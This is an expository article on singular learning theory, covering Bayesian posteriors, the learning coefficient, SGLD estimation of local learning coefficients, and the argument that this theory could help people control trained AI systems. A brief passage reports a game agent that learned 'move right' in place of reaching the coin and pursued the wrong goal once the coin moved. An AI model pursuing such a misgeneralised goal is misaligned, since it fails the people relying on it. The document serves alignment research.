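# Singular learning theory and the Bayesian case for controlling learned AI systems

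## Learning as choosing probable parameters, and the argument built on it

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies Bayesian learning, in which a statistician starts with an opinion about which settings of a model are plausible and revises that opinion as data come in. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, has developed the theory with students and collaborators for more than two decades. Classical statistics assumes that every change to a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, changes what the model does. Watanabe's theory covers models that violate this assumption, including the neural networks on which nearly all current AI systems run. Changing many of a neural network's parameters together can leave its behaviour exactly the same.

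Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that his group first asked what they could learn about neural networks from the theory and only later turned to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Proponents of applying the theory to alignment argued in 2024 that if people want to control systems produced by learning rather than direct design, and if learning means choosing parameters that are probable given a dataset and a model, then they have good reason to study how this kind of learning works. Proponents add that it is still poorly understood, that both proofs and experiments can improve that understanding, and that the results will be useful for alignment. This form of the argument leaves open whether ordinary training is Bayesian at all.

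Much of the argument depends on the contrast between learning and design. A bridge's designer chooses each part and can say what it is for, whereas a neural network starts out unorganised and acquires an internal structure during training that nobody specifies. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that most current alignment techniques do not change this. Developers train a model further on examples of good conduct, or on human judgements of its answers, but they are still only changing the data and letting training do the rest. Their influence over the finished system is therefore indirect, and its extent depends on what training does with the data.

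### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many parameters, also called weights; the largest networks have trillions. A setting of all the parameters is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per parameter. This point determines how the network maps inputs to outputs. A language model's input is text, and its output is a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next.

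The loss measures how badly a parameter setting does on a body of data. It is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct output. If a language model gave a probability of one half to the word that actually followed, that example adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged. A probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6, and a probability of one adds nothing.

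Training starts from random parameters and repeatedly nudges them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) writes the step as w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the current setting, L the loss, ∇L its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and η a small number that sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset every time would be far too slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples at each step. This makes each step's direction slightly wrong, but about right on average.

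SGD moves a single parameter setting along one path until it stops, without ever referring to the probability of a setting. *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024) compares this with a Bayesian method, which gives every possible setting a starting probability, adjusts those probabilities according to how well each setting predicts the data, and then draws one setting at random from the resulting distribution. A computer can do this for a network with seven parameters but not, even approximately, for one with seven billion, which is why nobody builds large AI systems this way. The Bayesian method is attractive because mathematicians can prove things about it.

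### From loss to posterior

The exact Bayesian recipe uses three terms. The prior is the probability distribution over parameters before any data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest an independent bell curve for each weight, by analogy with the random numbers from which training starts. The likelihood of a parameter setting is the probability that the model with that setting assigns to the whole dataset. The posterior is the distribution over parameters after taking the data into account, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

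Loss enters through the likelihood. For n independent examples the likelihood is a product of n probabilities, one per example. The loss is the average of their negative logarithms, so n times the loss is the negative logarithm of the whole product, and the likelihood equals exp(−n × loss). Hence

posterior density at w ∝ exp(−n × loss at w) × prior density at w

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": one further constant, the same for every w, makes the total probability equal to one.

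Because of the factor n, a difference in loss too small for any user to notice has an overwhelming effect on the posterior once there are enough data. If two parameter settings are equally plausible under the prior and have losses of 0.50 and 0.51, then after 100 examples the first has 2.7 times the posterior density of the second. After 1,000 examples the ratio is about 22,000, and after 10,000 it is about 2.7 × 10^43.

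Some papers, including *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), put an extra constant β in the exponent to adjust how strongly the data influence the posterior. When β is zero, the data have no effect and the posterior is the same as the prior. As β grows, the probability concentrates around the best-fitting parameters. The formula above is the case β = 1.

The word "learning" therefore has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. In machine learning it usually means training by SGD, which unfolds over training steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives the Bayesian meaning, in which learning is the change in the posterior over parameters as the number of examples, n, increases. In this second process, probability shifts from some parts of parameter space to others, but no point moves through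 the space.

### Density and mass

"Parameters of high posterior probability" is ambiguous, and the argument is sound on only one reading. The formula above gives a density, which is probability per unit of length, or of volume when there are several parameters. The probability that a draw from the posterior lands in some region is the density added up over that region, called the region's mass.

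The region with the highest posterior density may not hold the most probability mass. Suppose a model has a single parameter whose posterior consists of a spike and a plateau. The spike has density 10 and width 0.01, so it holds a mass of 0.1. The plateau has density 1 and width 0.9, so it holds 0.9. The density is highest in the spike, but nine in ten draws come from the plateau. In Järviniemi's description, the height of such a bump depends on how well its best setting performs, and its width depends on how quickly performance drops as the parameters move away from that setting. A tall, narrow bump is therefore an excellent solution that needs its parameters to be exactly right, while a low, wide one is a mediocre solution that tolerates some error.

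With more parameters, width matters far more, because the widths in each direction multiply to give the volume. A region twice as wide as another in each of a hundred directions has about 10³⁰ times the volume. To hold equal mass, the smaller region would need a likelihood higher by the same factor. On ten thousand examples, its loss would have to be roughly 0.007 lower per example, which is small but not negligible. Real networks have billions of directions.

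A second reason to care about mass is that density depends on how one writes the parameters down. Suppose someone rescales the axis so that the stretch under the spike becomes a hundred times longer. The spike's density falls from 10 to 0.1 and its width grows from 0.01 to 1, but its mass is still 0.1 and the model computes the same thing as before. A theory about peaks of density would therefore depend partly on the choice of notation.

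Singular learning theory therefore works with regions of parameter space. For a region U, let Z(U) be the integral of exp(−n × loss) × prior over U. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write the posterior probability of U as Z(U) divided by the same integral over the whole space. The negative logarithm of Z(U) is the region's free energy, a name from physics, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* uses the term "internal models" for the distinct regions where posterior probability concentrates.

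SGD returns a single point, and a single point has no posterior mass. The claim that training finds high-posterior parameters must therefore mean that training stops at a point in a region of high posterior mass. The rest of the argument relies on this meaning.

### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The loss measures how well a network fits its training data. Developers also test the network on held-out examples from the same source, and good results there show that it has not just memorised its training set. Neither measurement is enough to predict how the network will behave on different kinds of input, which is called out-of-distribution generalisation. This is often what matters most for a system that people release into a changing world.

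Levine gives the example of a video game agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right. With the coin there, "move right" and "go to the coin" produced the same actions and earned the same score, so no test on those levels could have distinguished them. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still played skilfully but pursued the wrong goal.

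Large networks leave much room for such ambiguity. Levine cites experiments in which networks reached zero training error even after experimenters replaced the correct labels with random ones. He also cites a construction in which a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. A model this flexible can match its training data and do almost anything on other inputs.

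If two solutions have the same loss on the data, they have the same likelihood. The posterior may still heavily favour one of them, because posterior mass also depends on the prior and the volume of the region around each solution. This matters for alignment because, if SGD has similar biases, a theory of the posterior could give some indication, before anyone moves the coin, of which rule a network is likely to have learned.

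### Two other claims called Bayesian

The claim that training selects probable parameters is easy to confuse with two others that use the same vocabulary.

One claim is that a trained network performs Bayesian inference on its input. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tested this on tasks whose correct posterior can be calculated exactly. In one, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) read pairs of symbols drawn from a hidden one-to-one matching of twenty inputs with twenty outputs, and had to predict the partner of an input it had not yet seen. Since no output occurs twice, the correct prediction gives equal probability to each unused output. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such matchings and the network trained on 100,000, so it could not have relied on memory. On this task and another, which required tracking a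 hidden state that changes over time, the uncertainty in the network's predictions matched the exact calculation to within about a thousandth of a bit.

The result concerns what the network computes, and it would hold whatever procedure had found the weights. Agarwal and colleagues write, "We do not claim a Bayesian posterior over network weights." Conversely, someone could draw an image classifier's weights from an exact posterior and get a network that does nothing resembling Bayesian inference when it classifies an image.

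The other claim is a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a new kind of system. In his talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, he imagines a robot in front of two doors, with two theories that fit everything it has seen. Under the first theory, people die if it goes left and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake if it goes left and nothing happens if it goes right. A system that has settled on the second theory goes left. If the theories are equally likely, there is a one in two chance that the system settled on the second and a one in two chance that the first is true, so there is a one in four chance that people die. A system that considers both theories goes right, since neither predicts harm there. Bengio proposes that such a system estimate the probability that an action would cause harm, averaged over all the theories that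 fit the data, and reject the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

In Bengio's notation, θ stands for a theory of how the world works, although it usually stands for parameters. The number of theories grows exponentially, so a computer cannot list them or average over them directly, and his group trains neural networks to propose the probable ones. Bengio is planning a system to build, while the argument for singular learning theory is about systems that companies already train in the ordinary way. The two share the observation that data rarely single out one explanation. Bengio responds by keeping all the explanations and acting cautiously, whereas singular learning theorists want to know which one ordinary training keeps.

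### The four premises

Written out, the argument rests on four premises.

1. Training roughly selects high-posterior parameters, meaning parameters that lie in regions of high posterior mass.
2. Singular learning theory describes which regions those are.
3. The region in which a network ends up bears on whether the network is safe.
4. People can turn this knowledge into control over the systems they train.

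Nobody has proved the first for networks of practical interest, as its supporters acknowledge. Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD lacks a rigorous theoretical justification, but that it yields predictions researchers can check by experiment. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* calls the link conjectural, and Levine counts it among the central open questions. The word "roughly" also needs a more precise meaning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that after t steps, SGD favours the same solutions as a Bayesian posterior would given n examples, for some n that rises with t. This is specific enough to be falsified, but its scope is limited because the formula for the posterior above assumes independent examples. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, its own actions help to produce its data.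 Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list this as a further challenge for any such theory.

The second premise is the most secure, because most of it is mathematics. Watanabe's theorems describe how much posterior mass collects around a solution as n grows, in terms of its loss and its learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the nearby parameters have almost the same loss. *Patterning* (2026) states that among solutions of equal loss, the learning coefficient determines which one the posterior favours. However, the theorems describe what happens as n tends to infinity. At any finite n, the formula leaves out smaller terms, and Murfet conceded to Filan that these could in principle cancel the predicted effects, even in toy systems.

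The agent's failure in the coin game gives the third premise some support, since it depended on which of two well-fitting rules the agent had learned. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, describes a related alignment problem: no parameter in a singular model has a unique role, so a designer cannot check the parameters to establish that the model has learned what was intended. This is a reason to study whole regions of parameter space, but it also suggests that inspection will be hard. The third premise does not imply that the probable region is the safe one, since a posterior could put most of its mass on "move right".

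The fourth premise is the most demanding, because knowing which solution is probable is not enough to change it. A sceptic replied in 2024 that no one had yet named a plausible use for the theory that ordinary testing would not serve as well. The obvious way to change the solution is through the training data, which developers already use, because the posterior depends on the data through the loss. To do this deliberately, they would have to know which change in the data shifts posterior probability toward the solutions they want.

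One of the four can fail without the others failing. If SGD turned out to ignore the posterior, Watanabe's theorems would remain true of Bayesian statistics but lose most of their relevance to AI, while the problem with the coin would be just as serious. A weaker case for the theory might survive even then. The learning coefficient describes the shape of the loss around a given solution, and researchers can estimate it however the network was trained. If the estimates reliably tracked something about how networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, developers could use them without believing that training is Bayesian, but they would have to rely on experiments alone to learn when to trust them.

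## Singular models and the learning coefficient

In classical statistical models, the posterior approaches a bell curve around one best parameter setting as data accumulate, and the curve narrows at a known rate. The number of parameters then determines how quickly the region of good settings shrinks. A neural network usually has no single best setting, and its posterior can have a much more complicated shape. Watanabe's theory replaces the parameter count with the learning coefficient, written λ.

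### Regular models

Statisticians call a model regular if it meets two conditions, which *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) states in their usual form. First, no two parameter settings give the same behaviour. Second, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, which for this kind of matrix is the same as invertible, at every setting. The matrix records how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters, singly and in pairs. If it is positive definite, a small step in any direction changes the predictions, and the loss rises from its minimum with the square of the step.

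A straight line with unknown slope and intercept, fitted to noisy measurements at several points, is a regular model. Changing the slope, the intercept or both gives a different line.

The loss of a regular model is bowl-shaped near its minimum. In suitable coordinates, the extra loss is a sum of squares, one for each of the d parameters. The posterior density depends on the loss through exp(−n × loss), so it approaches a Gaussian as the sample size n grows. Its width in each direction shrinks like 1/√n, so the volume it covers shrinks like n^(−d/2). The Bayesian information criterion, a 1978 formula for choosing between models, uses this result to penalize each model by (d/2) log n for its complexity.

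### A network with two weights

A network that computes w₁·w₂·x, multiplying its input by one weight and the result by another, breaks both conditions. Only the product of the weights affects the output. If the correct output is 6x, the settings (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−3, −2) all produce it, as does every other point on the curve w₁w₂ = 6. The Fisher information matrix is also never invertible. When the inputs have an average square of 1 and the output noise has variance 1, the matrix has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁², and both off-diagonal entries are w₁w₂. Its determinant is therefore w₁²w₂² − (w₁w₂)², which is zero for all weights.

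If the correct output is always zero, either weight can be zero while the other takes any value, so the perfect settings form a cross along the two axes. The point where the axes meet is a singularity. Every entry of the matrix is zero there, and the posterior around it does not resemble a bell curve, no matter how much data there is. A model that fails either condition for regularity is called singular.

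Larger networks have many more redundancies of this kind, and *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists the common ones. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output, and neither does swapping two hidden units along with their connections. These symmetries hold throughout parameter space, but other redundancies exist only at some parameter values. If a unit never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Because of these local redundancies, the parameters can vary much more freely around some solutions than others, even within one network.

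### Volume near a solution

To measure this freedom, take a solution w* at a local minimum of the loss and allow a small amount of extra loss, ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) goes to zero as well (or would, for any solution that a singular or regular model can have), and λ measures how fast. The general law, due to Watanabe and adapted to single solutions by Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, is

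V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out and the volume is simply proportional to ε^λ. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so that more parameter settings remain when the tolerance is tight.

For example, if the extra loss is w₁² + w₂², the parameter settings with loss within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, which is proportional to ε¹, so λ = 1. This is the regular case, in which λ always equals d/2, where d is the number of parameters.

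If a model has a single weight w and its extra loss is w⁴, the extra loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). This interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, half the value for a regular model with one parameter. With a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, w can range from −0.1 to 0.1, whereas a loss of w² would confine it to between −0.01 and 0.01.

The third example, w₁²w₂², describes the two-weight network when the correct output is zero, up to a constant factor. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the good settings are those with |w₁w₂| < √ε. They form a cross whose arms narrow away from the centre. Its area is 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε). In the leading term, ε has power 1/2 and the logarithm has power 1, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

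| Extra loss | Volume within ε | λ | m | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

The two losses with two weights differ greatly in the area of weights that keeps the loss within a given tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.22, roughly 700 times as much. At a tolerance of 0.000001, the ratio is about 10,000.

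Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of information. Specifying a region that takes up a fraction f of the available volume requires −log₂ f bits. If the tolerance (the allowed extra loss) is already small, halving it multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so specifying the smaller region takes about λ more bits. That is one bit for the disc and a quarter of a bit for w⁴. For the cross, the number approaches half a bit, but slowly because of the logarithm. It is 0.41 when the tolerance starts at 0.0001 and 0.47 when it starts at one in a trillion. Two models with the same λ can therefore require different numbers of extra bits at any tolerance a computer can test.

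The exponent does not depend on how steep the bowl is. If the extra loss were w₁² + 100w₂², the good region would be an ellipse with a tenth of the disc's area, but λ would still be 1. Steepness affects only the constant c, which matters less and less as ε shrinks. Unlike posterior density and curvature-based measures of flatness, λ also does not depend on which coordinates are used for the parameters. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates can multiply the volume only by a factor between two fixed constants, so the exponent stays the same. λ does depend on the data, because the data determine which changes to the parameters raise the loss. None of this settles whether a low λ makes a solution simple in any wider sense.

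### What resolution of singularities achieves

Nobody can calculate the volume by hand for most losses. The good settings of a real network form surfaces in millions of dimensions that cross, fold and come to sharp points. Watanabe handled this with resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees that near any solution there is a change of coordinates after which the extra loss is a product of powers of the new coordinates, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) and so on. The factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume also becomes a product of powers, u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) and so on, apart from a factor that is never zero. This divides the problem into pieces in which the solution set consists of flat walls meeting at right angles, so a mathematician can calculate the volume one coordinate at a time.

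A single coordinate with powers 2k and h gives a volume proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). λ is the smallest of these exponents over all coordinates and all pieces, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one piece that share it. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² is already a product, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights. Both exponents are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. In w₁²w₂⁴, an example from Lau and colleagues, the exponents are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4.

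Substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the sum w₁² + w₂² into the product u₁²(1 + u₂²), whose second factor is never zero. This substitution scales volume by |u₁|, so k = 1 and h = 1, and the exponent is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

Watanabe could therefore prove that the volume law holds for singular models in general, and derive from it how posterior mass behaves where no bell curve fits. The proof requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and the data to satisfy a technical condition called relatively finite variance. Lau and colleagues note that the second condition holds automatically when some setting of the model reproduces the true distribution exactly, but that it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. Hironaka's theorem guarantees only that suitable coordinates exist, and finding them is so laborious that Sergeant-Perthuis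 and colleagues call it generally impractical.

### From one number per model to one per solution

Watanabe defined λ for a whole model, using the volume around all of its best settings. A trained network has just one setting, so Lau and colleagues count only the volume within a small ball around it and call the result the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Watanabe's λ is the smallest LLC among the model's best settings.

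The LLC can differ between solutions that compute the same function. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) considers a small network that multiplies its input x by a weight a, raises the result to a power and multiplies it by a second weight b. If the power is 2, the output is b·a²·x². When the correct output is zero, the extra loss is proportional to b²a⁴, and the perfect settings again form a cross. On the arm where b is zero and a is not, the loss rises with the square of b, so the LLC is 1/2. On the arm where a is zero and b is not, the loss rises with the fourth power of a, so the LLC is 1/4. Both arms output zero for every input, but more of the settings near the second arm have very low loss.

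Graziani's main results show two reasons why λ can be less than half the number of weights. The first is symmetry. In networks whose units raise their input to a power, λ at ordinary settings with every unit in use is half the difference between the number of weights and the number of independent symmetries. The two-weight network has one such symmetry, since multiplying w₁ by any nonzero number and dividing w₂ by it leaves the output unchanged, so λ = (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2 wherever the product w₁w₂ is not zero. The second reason is that at some special settings, changing the weights in a further direction has no first-order effect on the output, and λ falls below the value given by symmetry alone.

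### Where exact values are known

Mathematicians have worked out λ for a fairly small number of models, including mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and some Bayesian networks. Deep linear networks are the most useful of these models for testing estimates of λ. They multiply the input by a series of matrices, with no other operation in between. Such a network can represent the same functions as a single matrix, provided that none of its layers is too narrow, but its parameter space has a complicated geometry. Miki Aoyagi, a mathematician at Nihon University, found the learning coefficient for any number of layers of any widths. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) restates the formula and extends her results to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

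For L layers of equal width H, without bias terms, and a target matrix of rank r, her formula reduces to

λ = r(2H − r)/2 + (H − r)²(L + 1)/(4L)

plus a correction of at most L/16, which vanishes when L divides H − r. Suppose the width is ten and the target is zero. One layer has 100 weights and λ = 50, the regular value. Two layers have 200 weights, but λ falls to 37.5. Ten layers have 1,000 weights and λ = 27.5, and further layers leave it there. Lau and colleagues saw the same pattern when they computed λ for random deep linear networks with between 2 and 800 hidden layers: it decreased with depth even though the number of weights rose.

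*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) proves an upper bound on the LLC for networks with one hidden layer, at certain parameter settings where some of the hidden units are redundant. The formula can be interpreted as a shopping problem. The budget is the number of weights leading into the redundant units, and the shopper wants at most as many items as there are weights leading out of them. Each item's price is the exponent of a term in the activation function's series expansion, and the stock at each price is limited. The shopper buys the cheapest items first and can buy fractions of an item. Twice the LLC is at most the number of items bought plus the rank of the Fisher information matrix.

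For the network b·a²·x² with a target of zero, the budget is 1 and the only item uses 2, so only half an item fits. Kurumadani's upper bound is therefore 1/4, which is the exact learning coefficient at the centre of the cross, where a = b = 0. The bound agrees with known values whenever there is one input, but it can be too high with more inputs. For the two-layer linear network of width ten, it gives 50, while the true value is 37.5.

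*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) gives a formula for the learning coefficient λ of networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. Each hidden unit adds (inputs + outputs − 1)/2 to λ until the network can compute every function of its type, after which λ stops rising. The formula holds at typical solutions, but special ones can have a lower λ.

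Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues present the first algorithm that computes the LLC exactly for any two-parameter model whose extra loss behaves like a polynomial. The algorithm plots the powers in each term of the polynomial as a point on a grid, draws the boundary of the region above and to the right of those points, and finds where the diagonal crosses it. The LLC, λ, is one divided by either coordinate of the crossing. For w₁²w₂² the crossing is at (2, 2), so λ = 1/2, and for w₁² + w₂² it is at (1, 1), so λ = 1.

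Some polynomials need a change of coordinates first. The loss (w₁ − w₂)² also appears to give 1, but substituting u = w₁ − w₂ turns it into u², which gives the correct answer, 1/2. An older method for finding such changes could run forever on certain polynomials. The new algorithm identifies these cases and always finishes. Two parameters are far too few for a practical network, but researchers can check their estimates against the exact answers.

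### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

For a network of realistic size, researchers have to estimate the LLC. Lau and colleagues do so by measuring how much the loss rises when the parameters wander randomly around a solution. They let the parameters follow a modified posterior, with density proportional to

exp(−nβ × loss at w − (γ/2) × squared distance from w to w*)

Setting β to 1/log n spreads the distribution out, which statisticians call tempering. The term with γ pulls the parameters back towards w*, so that the distribution stays near the solution under study. The estimate is

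estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss under this distribution − loss at w*)

This works because of the volume law. If the volume of settings with loss within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ, and each setting has weight exp(−nβ × extra loss), then the extra loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so a solution with an LLC of 100 would have a mean extra loss of only 0.0014.

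Watanabe proved in 2013 that an estimate of this form is correct on average as n grows, if the parameters stay within a bounded region. The pull towards w* is a practical substitute for this restriction. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull gives the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ.

The average cannot be calculated exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise.

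1. Start at w*, the parameters of the trained network.
2. Draw a small random batch of data, and compute the loss and its gradient on that batch.
3. Record the loss.
4. Update the parameters by w ← w − (η/2) × [nβ × gradient + γ(w − w*)] + noise, where η is the step size and the noise is a fresh Gaussian draw of variance η for each parameter.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.
6. Discard the early part of the run, in which the loss is still climbing away from its starting value.
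7. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

Each repetition takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training. Lau and colleagues ran 10,000 to 50,000 steps in their tests on deep linear networks and kept only the last tenth.

The estimate depends on the settings. If the steps are too small or the run is too short, the parameters do not spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the calculation becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or the program returns no number. If γ is too large, the pull toward w* outweighs the loss and the samples no longer reflect the loss's shape. If γ is too small, the parameters can move to a region with lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. The best step size also varies with network size. Lau and colleagues used steps 25 times smaller at 100 million parameters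 than at 1,000.

### How well the estimates match known values

Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with Aoyagi's exact values on several hundred random deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the exact values closely across that range, and they remained accurate when the researchers used solutions found by SGD instead of ones they had constructed. However, Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect solutions, while the researchers had picked solutions at random. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that Aoyagi's values were therefore only lower bounds on the correct LLCs.

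Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this weakness by constructing solutions whose individual LLCs they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate possible (those with the lowest LLC), in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Others were more typical, in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, beyond which the exact calculation takes too long. They then tested SGLD and four related samplers.

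Every sampler was correct on average at some step size, but with plain SGLD, a substantial share of runs failed at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step size for each parameter, RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run. They also ranked solutions more accurately, which is often all researchers need when following one network through training.

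In the smaller networks, where Hitchcock and Hoogland could compare typical solutions with the most degenerate ones, the errors differed between the two. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers' estimates were consistently too high at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. This is a serious problem for comparisons, since a difference between two estimates could partly come from the sampler's error at each solution.

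Generalizing from deep linear networks to the networks people use requires a further assumption, because the benchmark leaves out some of the ways a network can be degenerate. In deep linear networks, the LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. In other models it can be lower. For example, when the loss is w⁴, there is one such direction but the LLC is 1/4.

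Hitchcock and Hoogland also ran the samplers on a four-layer language model. The correct values for this model are unknown, so they could check only whether the estimates were consistent. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves during training, but plain SGLD did not. When the steps were too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers without warning.

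One way to choose sampler settings is to tune them first on deep linear networks, whose LLCs are known. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) did this to narrow the range of γ and to choose RMSProp-SGLD over plain SGLD. This helps rule out poor settings, but it cannot show that the remaining ones suit a different kind of network.

No theorem guarantees that the samplers work. The existing proofs that SGLD samples from the right distribution assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from a solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than those proofs allow. They also call the accuracy of the samplers near a solution an open theoretical problem.

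### Estimates away from a minimum

The definition of the LLC assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss. This assumption can fail during training, when the network is still moving downhill, yet researchers often want to follow the LLC then. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates the estimate for the extreme case of a slope with no curvature. The samples drift downhill until the pull towards w* balances the slope, so their average loss is lower than the loss at w*. In the notation used here, the estimate is −(nβ)² × (gradient length)²/γ.

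This number is negative and depends on γ, which the researcher chooses. With a million examples, γ = 1 and a gradient of length 0.0001, it is about −52. A real loss would usually curve upwards before the samples had drifted so far, but the calculation shows that even a slight slope can distort an estimate. A researcher who sees a negative value can at least tell that something is wrong. If the slope only partly cancels the rise in loss from curvature, the estimate is positive but too low, and the researcher can't detect the error from the number alone.

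In 2019 the statistician Imai proposed estimating λ from the variance of the loss instead of its average. The gamma distribution has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)² also gives λ, without requiring the loss at the minimum. On Cai's plain slope, however, this estimate is wrong by the same amount in the other direction, since it is positive even though there is no minimum nearby.

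The variance also picks up noise from the batches, because the same network's loss differs from batch to batch. Cai corrects for this by evaluating each sampled setting on several batches and subtracting the variation between them. In five small networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, this noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance after 40 passes through the data. The correction also changed the shape of the curves. Between 40 and 100 passes, the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks, while the corrected values reached a low point in the middle of training and then rose again. The correction does not remove the effect of the slope, so at a point that is not a minimum, the estimate still depends on the strength of the pull. Researchers can compare two such estimates only if the pull was equally strong in both.

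## How the posterior trades accuracy against complexity

The learning coefficient measures how much room there is around a solution, not how good the solution is. Posterior mass depends on both, and Watanabe's free energy formula combines them. For a region U around a solution w*, after n examples,

free energy of U = n × loss at w* + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms

Here λ and m are the local learning coefficient (LLC) and multiplicity from the volume law, and the logarithms are natural. A lower free energy means a more probable region, so the first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity. Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the first term grows about tenfold, while log n rises only from 6.9 to 9.2.

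### From volume to free energy

The free energy is the negative logarithm of Z(U), the integral of exp(−n × loss) × prior over the region. The loss at each setting is the loss at w* plus the extra loss. The loss at w* is constant over the region, so it comes out of the integral as the factor exp(−n × loss at w*). The negative logarithm of this factor, n × loss at w*, is the first term of the formula.

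This leaves the integral of exp(−n × extra loss) × prior. A setting whose extra loss is far below 1/n keeps nearly all its prior weight, while one whose extra loss is 10/n keeps about 1/22,000 of it. The integral is therefore roughly the prior volume of the settings whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. This volume is proportional to n^(−λ) × (log n)^(m−1), by the volume law with ε = 1/n, and its negative logarithm gives the second and third terms.

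The approximation is easy to check for a model with one weight and a uniform prior between −1 and 1. At n = 10,000, the integral is about 0.091 if the extra loss is w⁴ and about 0.0089 if it is w². The LLCs are 1/4 and 1/2, so the formula predicts a ratio of 10,000^(1/4) = 10. The actual ratio is 10.2, and the difference comes from the bounded terms.

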